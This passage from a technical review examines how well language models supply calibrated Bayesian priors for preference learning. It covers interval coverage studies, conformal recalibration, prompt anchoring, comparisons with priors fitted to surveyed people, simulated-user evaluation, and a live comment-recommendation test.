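Calibration is easiest to test on quantities with known answers. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics and give a 95% interval for each. The statistics covered personality, health and jobs. One was the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the true values from raw data and chose statistics that do not appear in that form in published sources.

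About 95% of the models' intervals should have contained the true value, but only 9% to 44% did, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with coverage of 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Coverage can be translated into an error in the spread. If a model's errors are normal and centred on zero, and its stated spread is k times too small, a 95% interval contains the truth with probability

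P(|Z| < 1.96/k)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Coverage of 44% gives k ≈ 3.4, and coverage of 9% gives k ≈ 17. Because a prior's strength depends on the inverse square of its spread, a learner that used these spreads would give the prior about 11 times as much weight as it deserved in the first case and about 300 times as much in the second.

Some of the misses came from estimates that were off in a consistent direction. On questions about percentages in an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Wider intervals would contain more of these true values, but the best guesses would still be too low.

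Hobor and colleagues ran most of the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At higher effort, the models stated wider intervals relative to their estimates, but coverage did not change significantly. In a small additional test, access to web search made the estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, though not significantly. Letting a model search for evidence is evidently not equivalent to giving it a dossier that someone has selected and checked.

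*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found a less uniform pattern with older models. The models gave a full distribution for each of 178 quantities, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The quantities came from filtering three large datasets on randomly chosen conditions. The models were overconfident about company finances and health, and underconfident about jobs and pay. Their uncertainty was a good guide to their accuracy on the health questions, but not reliably on the others. If all the ranges are too narrow by the same factor, an analyst can correct them with a single multiplier, but this doesn't work if a range's width is unrelated to the size of the error.

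Renda and colleagues varied the temperature or reasoning effort, the system prompt and the elicitation method for two models, and none of these changes made much difference. One elicitation method asked for the parameters of a distribution, and another asked for five percentiles, including the quartiles. Asking human experts for quartiles seems to reduce their overconfidence, but it helped these models little.

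Poorly calibrated priors can still be useful. In the same study, the models' best guesses were typically about as accurate as an estimate from five random observations. With five real observations, estimates that used o4-mini's priors were closer to the truth than estimates that used a nearly flat prior about 70% of the time in all three domains. With 30 observations, this advantage disappeared for the health questions but not for the other two domains.

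### An answer to a different question

In one case, researchers could partly explain why the stated ranges were too narrow. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation between two columns of a dataset and give a standard deviation for its uncertainty. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of 2,096 cases, however familiar or obscure the columns were. When the researchers replaced the column names with random strings, leaving the model no information about the columns, it still gave 0.1 in 46 of 50 cases.

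The figure has a plausible source. If two columns are unrelated, the correlation calculated from n rows varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

which is almost exactly 0.1 for 100 rows. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what sample size it was assuming, it answered 100 every time. Its explanations of its own answers are weak evidence, but the arithmetic fits. The model apparently gave the sampling error of a typical study when the prompt was meant to elicit how little it knew about these particular columns.

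The 95% intervals from these stated distributions contained the true correlation 49% of the time. Gong and Castro Fernandez therefore stopped asking for a standard deviation. They asked only for the correlation and read off the probabilities that the model assigned to different numerical answers as it generated its reply. If it gave probability pⱼ to the answer rⱼ, their prior for the true correlation r is

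f(r) = (1/Z) × Σ pⱼ N(r; rⱼ, σ²)

This places a normal curve around each possible answer and weights the curve by the answer's probability. The constant Z makes the total probability between −1 and 1 equal to one. With σ set to 0.4, coverage rose to 89%.

The improvement came mainly from σ. The researchers chose 0.4 because it gave the best predictions for 300 other correlations whose values they knew. When they used the same probabilities with a standard rule for σ, which gave a median σ of 0.08, coverage was only 60%. The model's internal probabilities were also overconfident, and the researchers corrected this by fitting σ to the known correlations.

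High coverage alone does not make a prior useful, since a flat distribution over all correlations from −1 to 1 covered 92%. The logarithmic score, where lower is better, accounts for both width and accuracy. The flat prior scored 0.69, the corrected prior 0.27, and the normal distributions that GPT-4o stated 4.10. Taking GPT-4o's stated uncertainty at face value was therefore much worse than using the flat prior.

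### Stated ranges for one person's preferences

All of these tests concern statistics about populations or datasets, but a prior for a preference learner has to describe one person. In the survey of bank customers, an out-of-state bank lowered a card's utility by 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 between customers. With 946 customers, the sampling error of that average would be about 3.7/√946, or 0.12. A model that estimated the average this precisely could correctly give a spread of 0.12 for the average customer, but the right spread for one particular customer would be about 3.7, which is 31 times as large. If the prompt doesn't specify which spread is wanted, the model may well give the smaller one.

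Arcanjo and colleagues tested two ways of getting each prior's spread from the language model in their Agentic-Priors method, using 100 travellers from the Swiss survey. In the first, they asked the model for a plausible range for each quantity, such as the francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted the range into a standard deviation for the corresponding weight. In the second, they asked for each quantity eight times, varying the phrasing, temperature and random seed, and used the scatter of the answers. The table compares the log-loss of these priors with that of their standard method, which gives every weight a standard deviation of 1.

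| Spread of the prior | No choices | 1 choice | 3 choices | 6 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.689 | 0.624 |
| Ranges stated by the model | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times as wide | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.699 | 0.618 |
| Scatter of eight answers | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.765 |

The narrow priors did well before any feedback. The one based on eight answers predicted 70% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for the prior with the fixed spread. But over six choices its log-loss fell by only 0.056, compared with 0.229 for the fixed-spread prior, so a test run only before feedback would have favoured the prior that improved less with feedback.

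The stated ranges had to be made about 16 times as wide before the learner adapted as quickly as it did with the fixed spread, and by then its predictions before feedback were clearly worse. No amount of widening significantly beat the fixed spread in log-loss at any stage. The stated ranges varied by quantity, so if the widest had been for the trade-offs that were hardest to guess, the widened ranges should have done better than the fixed spread, which treats all weights alike.

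The test used one survey and one fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off. The researchers also chose the fixed spread using other travellers from the same survey, which may have given that spread an advantage. Still, the model's stated ranges were too narrow by a factor close to the largest implied by Hobor and colleagues' coverage figures.

### Recalibrating with known answers

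Conformal prediction can correct ranges that are too narrow without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Like Cooke's classical model, it relies on questions whose answers the analyst knows, but it uses them to widen the ranges rather than to weight experts.

In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, the language model gives a best guess ŷ and an interval of width w for each question. For every question with a known answer y, the analyst calculates how far off the guess was, measured in interval widths:

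s = |y − ŷ| / w

The analyst then sorts these scores from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage with n known answers, the multiplier q is the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. The new interval for any further question is

ŷ − qw to ŷ + qw

Suppose an analyst knows the value of time of 19 travellers. For 95% coverage, q is the largest of their 19 scores. Suppose that score comes from a traveller for whom the model guessed 25 francs an hour, with an interval from 20 to 30, when the true value was 50. The guess missed by 25 francs and the interval was 10 francs wide, so q = 25/10 = 2.5. If the model guesses 30 francs for a new traveller, with an interval from 25 to 35, the recalibrated interval extends 2.5 × 10 = 25 francs either side of the guess, from 5 to 55 francs. For 80% coverage, the analyst would use the 16th smallest score. If that were 1.2, the interval would run from 18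 to 42 francs.

After this correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject. The multiplier q was typically between 2 and 5. The corrected intervals extend q times the original interval's full width in each direction, so they were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals.

Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. But a 95% guarantee requires at least 19, because with fewer the formula's cutoff would lie beyond the largest score. Even with 19, the result depends entirely on the largest error.

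The guarantee also requires the new questions to resemble those with known answers, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. A multiplier estimated on health statistics has no guaranteed coverage for travellers' values of time, and one estimated on population averages does not carry over to individuals, who vary far more. To get calibrated priors about people's tastes, an analyst needs to estimate the multiplier on questions of that kind whose answers are known.

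A model's stated uncertainty about a utility weight is hard to check, because nobody observes the weight directly. Even after nine choices in a travel survey, a person's value of time is only an estimate, and treating it as the truth would mix its error with the model's. Choices, such as whether a person took the train, are observable, so it is easier to tune the prior's spread until the prior predicts hidden choices well, as Arcanjo and colleagues did. But an analyst who has choices from even a few dozen people could also use them to fit a population prior, and may then have less need for the language model.

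Coverage is also an average over people. If the intervals contained the true value for everyone in 90% of the population but only half the time for the remaining 10%, overall coverage would be 95%. People with unusual tastes are likely to be in that 10%, and a multiplier chosen for the whole population would not reveal their low coverage. An analyst can calculate a separate multiplier for each recognisable group, but needs a set of known answers from each group to do so.

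### Anchors and wording in the prompt

Any such correction applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model. Gong and Castro Fernandez advise tuning the spread again whenever the model, the prompting strategy or the task changes. Small changes to a prompt often have large effects, which makes this more than a minor inconvenience.

One reason for doubt is that prompts tend to contain numbers. A SHELF facilitator avoids suggesting numbers because they could anchor the expert. The prompt that Renda and colleagues used to elicit percentiles includes three worked examples, one of which gives a median of 0.68 for the share of online shoppers who complete a purchase. Such examples help a model produce the right format, but they might also pull its estimates towards the numbers shown.

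Anchoring can affect language models' estimates. In experiments with six small models, *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher anchors generally raised estimates, though the size of the effect varied greatly and Llama-2-7B's estimates sometimes fell. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models kept their answers despite anchors when they were confident but wrong, and shifted toward the anchors when they had low confidence, even if they were accurate. An estimate that stays the same when the anchor changes may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

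The result of an anchoring experiment can depend almost entirely on its design. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one, varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the anchor's distance from the answer, how the prompt presented the anchor, and the treatment of outliers. The effects ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked versions showing that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor. Vaccaro gives this as a reason to register such experiments in advance. It also makes published results a poor guide to how an anchor will affect any particular prompt used to elicit a prior. Someone using such a prompt can easily test it by adding an irrelevant high number to one copy and a low number to another, then comparing the answers.

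Even without numbers, a prompt's wording can affect a model's answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model rate material for research on business strategy, and found that rearranging the clauses of the instructions shifted the ratings by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models two similarly worded requests to rank the same genes. Depending on the model, the two lists ranged from nearly identical to almost entirely different. Each request could give very stable results when repeated, so repeating a single prompt would not have revealed the difference. Some of the difference may have been appropriate, because the requests differed slightly in emphasis.

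A prompt can also contain part of the prior. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) had language models predict a curve from a few points and varied only what the prompt said about the curve's general shape. Correct hints improved the predictions, wrong ones misled the models, and the hints also changed how uncertain the predictions were. The prompts for Agentic-Priors contain similar hints. For example, the bank survey prompt says that cards usually appeal more to customers when interest and fees are low and rebates are large. This is sensible, but it means the analyst supplied some of the prior's information about the direction of people's preferences.

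Prompting a model with many different wordings, as in AutoElicit, does not by itself make the prior wide enough. The eight elicitations in the Swiss survey also varied in wording, and their spread was still far too small.

The same problem arises if a system puts a user's remarks into the prompt and asks for an updated estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 configurations of recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each gave the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then gave it again after one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Every configuration's estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 configurations, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned".

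The answer format also mattered. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, all 15 configurations gave fewer answers at the ends of the scale, but in most of them the new sentence also shifted the estimate less. The data did not include a correct size for the shift, so the experiment cannot show which wording or format gave the better update. Still, a system that writes "the user said she prefers trains" into a prompt may get a different estimate from one that writes "she prefers trains". A learner that records the choice itself and applies Bayes' rule avoids this because its update does not depend on wording.

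## How much such a prior helps

A prior with a badly chosen spread can still improve a learner's first predictions. In the most thorough test so far, Arcanjo and colleagues used seven public surveys of real people's choices to compare priors from Agentic-Priors with an uninformed prior, priors from AutoElicit, and priors fitted to other people's choices.

### Before the first answer

The surveys cover intercity travel in Switzerland, everyday trips in London, new cars in the United States and China, electric cars, beer and credit cards. The London survey records trips people actually made, and the others record choices among hypothetical options. Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people at random from each survey. For each person, they hid three choices, revealed the rest to the learner one at a time, and scored its predictions of the hidden three at every stage. They did this for five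 random orderings of each person's choices.

The table gives the percentage of hidden choices that each prior predicted correctly before the learner had seen any choices, followed by log-loss for two of the priors. In the "task only" column, the language model had information about the survey's topic but none about the person. In the "with profile" columns, it also had facts such as age, income or car ownership. The population prior is a hierarchical Bayes model that used the same facts and the choices of everyone outside the test group (between 284 and 1,204 people).

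| Survey | Uninformed | Task only | With profile | Population prior | Log-loss, uninformed | Log-loss, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 1.092 | 0.853 |
| London travel | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 1.405 | 1.128 |
| American cars | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 1.101 | 0.989 |
| Chinese cars | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 1.100 | 1.150 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 0.697 | 0.689 |
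| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 1.098 | 1.048 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 0.693 | 0.672 |

When the language model was given a profile, its prior was significantly more accurate than the uninformed one on all seven surveys, by 5 to 40 percentage points. This comparison exaggerates the two largest gains, on the Swiss and London surveys, because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25% respectively. Compared with random guessing, the gain was about 28 points on the Swiss survey and 37 on the London survey. On the electric car survey, where random guessing would score 50%, the gain was only 3.5 points.

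Log-loss improved significantly on six surveys, but sometimes by very little. On credit cards, it improved from 0.693 to 0.672, which means the geometric mean probability of the chosen card rose from 50% to 51%. The population prior raised it to 58%. The language model's prior predicted the right card 63% of the time, but its correct predictions were hardly more confident than its wrong ones.

On the Chinese car survey, accuracy rose by 7 points, but log-loss worsened from 1.100 to 1.150, a change that was not statistically significant. The Chinese and American car surveys asked the same questions, so the model may have less information about Chinese buyers. But the population prior was also only 50% accurate on the Chinese survey, so these buyers were hard to predict even with data on 348 others.

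The method of questioning the model made a large difference. AutoElicit, which asks the model for the weights directly, had worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on every survey except the Swiss one, even though it used the same language model. On electric cars, it was right 41% of the time, less often than a coin toss, and its log-loss was 1.28. But on the Swiss survey it was 69% accurate without profiles, which was better than Agentic-Priors did with profiles.

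### After the first few answers

The accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior shrank quickly. On the London, electric car and beer surveys, it disappeared after one observed choice, although a difference in log-loss remained. On Chinese cars, it fell to between 1 and 3 points. It lasted longest on Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, where it was still 2 to 4 points after 6, 12 and 11 choices respectively. Those were the last stages that all the test users reached.

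One choice can reveal a lot when the same kinds of option recur. A Londoner who drove on one trip will probably drive on the next, and a shopper who turned down both six-packs may not be a beer drinker. With the language model's prior, accuracy in London rose from 62% to 81% after three choices, while accuracy on American cars took twelve choices to rise from 52% to 68%. But repeated options cannot fully explain the difference, because the Swiss survey also offers the same modes of transport each time.

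The population prior mostly stayed ahead. To find out why, Arcanjo and colleagues swapped parts of the two priors, for example by combining the language model's best guesses with the population's spread. Before any choices, this swap changed accuracy by at most 2 points, so the population prior's initial lead came from better guesses. Once the learner had seen some choices, the spread mattered much more. After 11 credit card choices, the learner was 71% accurate with the language model's guesses and the usual fixed spread, and 77.5% accurate with the same guesses and the population's spread. With the full population prior, it was 78% accurate.

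The population's spread includes the correlations between weights, but the fixed spread does not. By the end of the credit card test, most of the accuracy lost by relying on the language model therefore came from missing information about how customers differ. The model's errors about the average customer mattered much less, because the person's own choices had largely corrected them.

### How many surveyed people the prior is worth

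The obvious alternative to asking a language model is to survey people. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted population priors to random surveys of different sizes, from two people upwards, and found the size at which the population prior overtook the language model's prior at cold start. They call this the exchange rate. It is measured in other people surveyed, unlike prior strength, which is measured in the user's own answers. The table gives the estimates with 95% intervals. "Under" means the population prior was already ahead with the smallest survey the software could fit.

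| Survey | People needed to match log-loss | People needed to match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 9.6 (5.8–23) | 5.9 (5.0–19) |
| London travel | 18 (13–21) | under 6 |
| American cars | 7.1 (5.5–8.4) | under 2 |
| Chinese cars | 5.7 (3.9–8.2) | 3.3 (under 2–10) |
| Electric cars | 18 (13–33) | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 (23–65) | 65 (19–432) |
| Credit cards | 12 (9.4–14) | 4.0 (under 2–6.7) |

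Measured by log-loss, the prior was as useful as data from about 6 to 40 people. Measured by accuracy, it was as useful as data from at most about 6 people on every survey except the one on beer. Seven American car buyers, at 15 choices each, supply 105 choices, which a company could collect in an afternoon.

The log-loss figures are higher partly because hierarchical models fitted to a handful of people can be badly overconfident, which worsens their log-loss but not their accuracy. This is why the prior for Chinese cars can match a model fitted to about six people in log-loss while doing no better than an uninformed prior. An analyst with only five completed questionnaires could avoid some of this overconfidence by using a wider spread than the fitted one, so the accuracy figures may be a better guide to how much information the language model provides.

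Small surveys catch up quickly because a few people are enough to estimate an average fairly well. Suppose a weight varies between people with standard deviation τ, and a survey reveals each respondent's weight exactly. If the analyst uses the average of N respondents to predict a new person's weight, the expected squared error is

τ² + τ²/N

The first term comes from the new person's difference from the true average. The second is the error in the estimated average, and with ten respondents it is already only a tenth of the first. If a language model's guess misses the true average by d, its expected squared error is τ² + d². The survey and the guess are equally good when

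N = τ² / d²

A guess that misses the average weight by half a standard deviation is about as accurate as the average from a survey of four people, and one that misses by a sixth of a standard deviation is about as accurate as a survey of 36. The weight for the out-of-state bank averages −3.6, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. The rating scale in Agentic-Priors stops at −1, so the guess misses by at least 2.6 and is at best as accurate as a survey of about two people. Real respondents make only a few choices each, so their weights are uncertain, and a survey would need to be somewhat larger than these figures to match the guess.

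Arcanjo and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both priors the same spread, taken from surveys of various sizes, so that they differed only in their best estimates. With ten respondents, the survey's estimates were 6 to 15 points more accurate on six of the seven datasets. Measured by log-loss, the language model's estimates were significantly better only for electric cars with ten respondents and for beer with up to 15. With 25 or more respondents, the survey's estimates were at least about as good on every dataset.

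Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, found numbers of a similar size using a different method. They had language models simulate answers to survey questions with known real results, then calculated confidence intervals from the simulated answers. Simulating more answers narrows the interval around the model's average, which may be wrong, so they looked for the largest number of answers at which the intervals still contained the real average often enough. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 respondents on American opinion questions, while all the models tested were worth about 20 or fewer at predicting how many pupils would get a maths question right. These figures concern population averages, so they do not show how well a model can predict one person's answers.

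The language models in Arcanjo and colleagues' evaluation were fairly small. The main one, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters and was cheap enough to query for every new user. The seven others had 8 to 31 billion, and none was a frontier model. By the formula above, a model with half the error would be worth four times as many people, so a better model could raise that number considerably. But size may not be the main limit, because an older model with 8 billion parameters was only 1 to 4 points less accurate than Qwen3-32B.

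### Knowledge of the task and of the person

A prior based on the task description alone, which is the same for everyone, did about as well on most of the surveys as one that also used the person's profile. Adding the profile raised accuracy by 15 points on the London survey, 8 on beer and 7 on Swiss travel. It made no significant difference on the three car surveys and lowered accuracy by a small but significant 3 points on credit cards. In log-loss, removing the profile noticeably changed the exchange rate only for Swiss travel, from about 10 people to 6, and for beer, from 38 to 22.

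This is due partly to the language model and partly to the profiles, which contained little useful information about many of these choices. The profiles raised the population prior's accuracy by 7 points on the London survey and 8 points on the beer survey, but by less than 2 points on each of the other surveys.

The most useful facts seem to be those closest to the choice. The London profiles mention driving licences, household cars and free travel passes, and the beer profiles state how often each shopper buys beer. A language model can infer that the one shopper who never buys beer will often choose to buy nothing. This may be why beer was the only survey where the prior improved accuracy as much as adding dozens of people would. But facts that seem relevant do not always help. The electric car profiles included the buyer's budget, daily mileage and access to charging, and these did not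 improve the prior.

The bank profiles contained only age, gender and income. Adding them barely improved the population prior, which suggests that they are only weakly related to which credit cards people prefer. The language model still adjusted its ratings for them, and its predictions got worse. Without choice data, a designer cannot tell whether a profile will improve predictions, as in London, or worsen them, as with credit cards.

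In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small benefit from individual information in a different setting. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did almost as well as one that also adapted to each person's own past ratings. A model that received a description of the person in its prompt ranked last, behind the unmodified model.

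### OPEN's user study

Arcanjo and colleagues replayed choices people had already made. In 2024, Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people who were using it. OPEN's prior comes from GPT-4's ranking of news topics.

The researchers compared six combinations of ways to ask questions and ways to predict answers, with 39 to 48 new participants for each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs, shown as headlines and opening lines. The score was the gain in accuracy since before the first answer, summed over the conversation. OPEN scored highest. When participants saw the raw feature lists instead of questions worded by GPT-4, the learner did much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

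The study supports OPEN's way of choosing and wording questions, but it does not isolate the value of the prior. None of the six combinations replaced GPT-4's ranking with equal spreads for all topics. The score also subtracts the accuracy that a prior provides at the start. Suppose one learner starts at 50% accuracy and is at 65% after every answer, while another starts at 62% and is at 70% after every answer. The first stays 15 points above its starting accuracy and the second stays 8 points above, so the first gets nearly twice the score although its predictions are always worse.

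### Learning which preferences go together

Once choices were available, the population prior's main advantage was that it captured how preferences vary together. Bose and colleagues built PEP (Preference Elicitation with Priors) around this kind of knowledge. PEP learns from complete profiles, which record how someone wants an AI assistant to answer a particular question. Each profile gives a preferred level from 1 to 5 for every criterion, such as humour or technical detail.

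For each criterion, PEP fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the preferred level from a person's other preferences. The inputs record which other criteria the person has answered questions about and the answers. PEP has 25 parameters for each of about 400 criteria, or roughly 10,000 in total. When a new user answers a question, PEP revises its predictions for the criteria it has not asked about and uses them to choose the next question. In one example, a user who disliked a conversational tone next got a question about formal definitions, while a user who liked it got one about humour. After five questions, GPT-4.1 writes a response to suit the predicted profile.

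Bose and colleagues scored responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. PEP averaged 81 across four sets of tasks, compared with 68.5 for an 8-billion-parameter language model they had trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. But a baseline that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored 75.5, so most of PEP's score came from knowing the average. PEP's five questions closed 24% of the gap between this baseline and the full profile, and five questions chosen at random closed 21%. When the researchers removed the correlations between preferences, asking questions barely improved on the population average.

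PEP's prior describes a population of simulated people. Their profiles come from the benchmark in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the personas, preferences and scoring rubrics. Three human annotators judged which attributes were relevant in 20 scenarios, with moderate agreement, but this did not test whether real people's preferences occur together as the profiles imply. A language model also plays the user who answers PEP's questions, and GPT-4.1 both writes and grades the responses.

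PEP learns which preferences go together in text written by language models, and the test compares its predictions with more profiles from the same source. PEP is therefore closer to the priors built from simulated people than to a hierarchical model of recorded choices. The method would work equally well with profiles from real people, but collecting them would require asking each person about every criterion. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences may be noisy, inconsistent or changing.

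### Testing a prior on simulated users

When language models supply both the prior and the test users, the evaluation can be circular. Suppose models exaggerate how much older Londoners like buses. A prior from one model would predict that a 63-year-old takes the bus, a simulated 63-year-old would choose it, and the shared mistake would count as a success. The charity email experiment by Alamdari and colleagues and the housing test by Eichelbeck and colleagues have the same weakness, since language models simulated the donors and the home-seekers.

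Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users can stand in for real ones by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Averaged over all participants, the simulated users' preferences among four models correlated with the real ones at 0.98 to 0.99. The simulations were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations instead. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so inconsistency in people's answers explains only part of the shortfall.

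The order of the models also strongly influenced the simulated users. In the version where GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%, although the researchers had randomised the order. A simulated test might therefore identify which of two priors is better on average, but it is a poor way to tell whether either fits particular people.

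The errors can overstate or understate the performance of the system under test. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks with simulated users and with real users in the United States. On the hardest tasks, agents succeeded 0% of the time with simulated users and 31% of the time with real users. On moderate tasks, they succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39% of the time with real users. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount could not correct both errors.

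Using a language model only as the judge does not avoid the problem. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted whether real users were satisfied with parts of a personalised research report. The models had information about each user and six worked examples, but did no better than always giving the most common answer.

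## How strongly the prior outweighs a person's own feedback

A user whose preferences differ from the prior can correct the learner's estimate only by answering questions, and few users answer many. The stronger the prior, the less those answers change the estimate. Language model outputs are a poor basis for setting that strength. The ranges a model states for a person's preferences are usually too narrow, which makes the prior too strong. If the prior is built from simulated choices instead, each one counted as data makes it stronger, and a designer can generate as many as the budget allows.

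### The prior's share of the estimate

Suppose a learner is estimating how often a user prefers a short answer to a long one. A Beta(a, b) prior has a mean of μ = a/(a + b) and a strength of k = a + b. If the user says yes s times in n answers, the posterior mean is (a + s)/(a + b + n), which can be rewritten as

posterior mean = [k/(k + n)] × μ + [n/(k + n)] × (s/n)

The prior's weight is therefore k/(k + n), and the user's own average gets the rest. The two weights are equal after k answers, and the prior's weight falls to 10% after 9k answers.

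A normal prior on a utility weight follows the same rule, with strength k = σ²/τ², where σ² is the noise variance of one answer and τ² is the variance of the prior. Because τ is squared, understating the spread by a factor of c multiplies the strength by c². If a prior with an accurate spread would count as one answer, the same prior with a spread 16 times too small counts as 16² = 256 answers. Arcanjo and colleagues found an error of about this size for one language model. The table gives the prior's weight for several strengths.

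| Prior strength | After 1 answer | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 91% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 40 | 98% | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 98% | 96% | 93% |

The right strength depends on how far people tend to be from the prior's guess. If one person's true value is a distance d from the prior mean, the expected squared error of the estimate after n answers is

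(k²d² + nσ²) / (k + n)²

This is smallest at k = σ²/d², however many answers the person gives. Nobody knows d for a new user, but τ² should equal the average of d² over users. That average includes both the variation between people and the error in the guess about the average person.

The same formula shows who benefits. The prior makes a person's estimate more accurate than their answers alone would when

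d² < σ² × (1/n + 2/k)

In the example, the honest strength is 1, so users typically differ from the guess by about σ. After ten answers, a prior of strength 1 improves the estimate for users within 1.45σ of the guess, who make up 85% of users if the differences are normal. At a strength of 256, the limit falls to 0.33σ and only 26% of users benefit. For users outside the limit, the learner's estimate would be more accurate without the language model's guess.

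A prior can also be too weak. When Arcanjo and colleagues widened the model's stated ranges 64-fold instead of 16-fold, log-loss after six choices on the Swiss survey rose from 0.618 to 0.724. With the 64-fold widening, predictions before any feedback were not much better than those of an uninformed prior.

### A prior worth 40 impressions

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested strong priors on the live South Korean comics platform Naver Webtoon, which shows readers' comments about a comic to interest other people in it. GPT-4.1 read each comment and estimated how often people would click on it. For the Gender Prior, it adjusted the estimate for how the comment might appeal to men or women. For the Content Prior, it raised the estimate if the comment expressed what was distinctive about the comic.

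The system converted each estimate μ into a Beta prior, rounding the products to whole numbers:

a = 1 + 40μ and b = 1 + 40(1 − μ)

It then used Thompson sampling, drawing a random click rate from each comment's posterior and displaying the ten comments with the highest draws. A control group had the same system with a Beta(1, 1) prior for every comment. The test ran for four weeks in March and April 2026, with about 595,000 users in each of the three groups.

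Lee and colleagues chose a prior strength of 40 to make the effect of the priors visible, not to get the most clicks. The platform displayed the median comment 12 times in a week, so the prior's weight was about 40/52, or 77%. For a comment at the 75th percentile, displayed about 40 times, the prior's weight was about half.

The real weight may have been higher, because the system keeps a separate posterior for each of eight segments, defined by gender and age. If the 12 impressions were a total across all segments and were divided evenly, each posterior would have 1.5 impressions and the prior's weight would be 96%. The system also discards clicks after seven days, so the prior's weight stays high for a comment that gets a steady 12 impressions a week. Reducing that weight to 10% takes 360 impressions within one week.

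The system learned about segments rather than individuals, so two 30-year-old women would share the same posterior, whatever either had clicked. A segment contains thousands of readers, who can quickly supply the 40 impressions needed to match the prior if the system shows them the comment. If a system kept a separate record for each person, matching a prior of the same strength would take 40 responses from each person.

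The priors helped most when a comment had a little feedback. For comments with 10 to 49 earlier impressions, the click rate was 9.5% higher with the Gender Prior than in the control group, and 7.8% higher with the Content Prior. Gains below ten impressions were not statistically significant. Beyond 200 impressions, the click rate was still 3.1% higher with the Gender Prior, but 4.2% lower with the Content Prior. Over the whole test, the Content Prior significantly reduced the click rate, by 5.7%, and the Gender Prior's 1.5% gain was not significant. These are relative changes to a click rate of about 1.8%.

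One likely reason for the reversal is that the content scores had no clear relationship with click rates in the control group, whereas the gender-adjusted scores did. Feedback should gradually override uninformative scores, but the seven-day window prevented this for many comments. A comment that collected 200 impressions evenly over four weeks would have only 50 in the window, so the prior would still have a weight of 44%. However, the comparison by number of impressions is confounded because each prior also influenced which comments the system showed often.

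Lee and colleagues suggest that the Content Prior drew fewer clicks but from more interested people, since those who clicked were 1.4% more likely to go on to read the comic, a difference just short of significance. Multiplying the click rate by the read rate gives about 4% fewer reads per impression than in the control group, so on this measure the higher read rate did not make up for the lost clicks.

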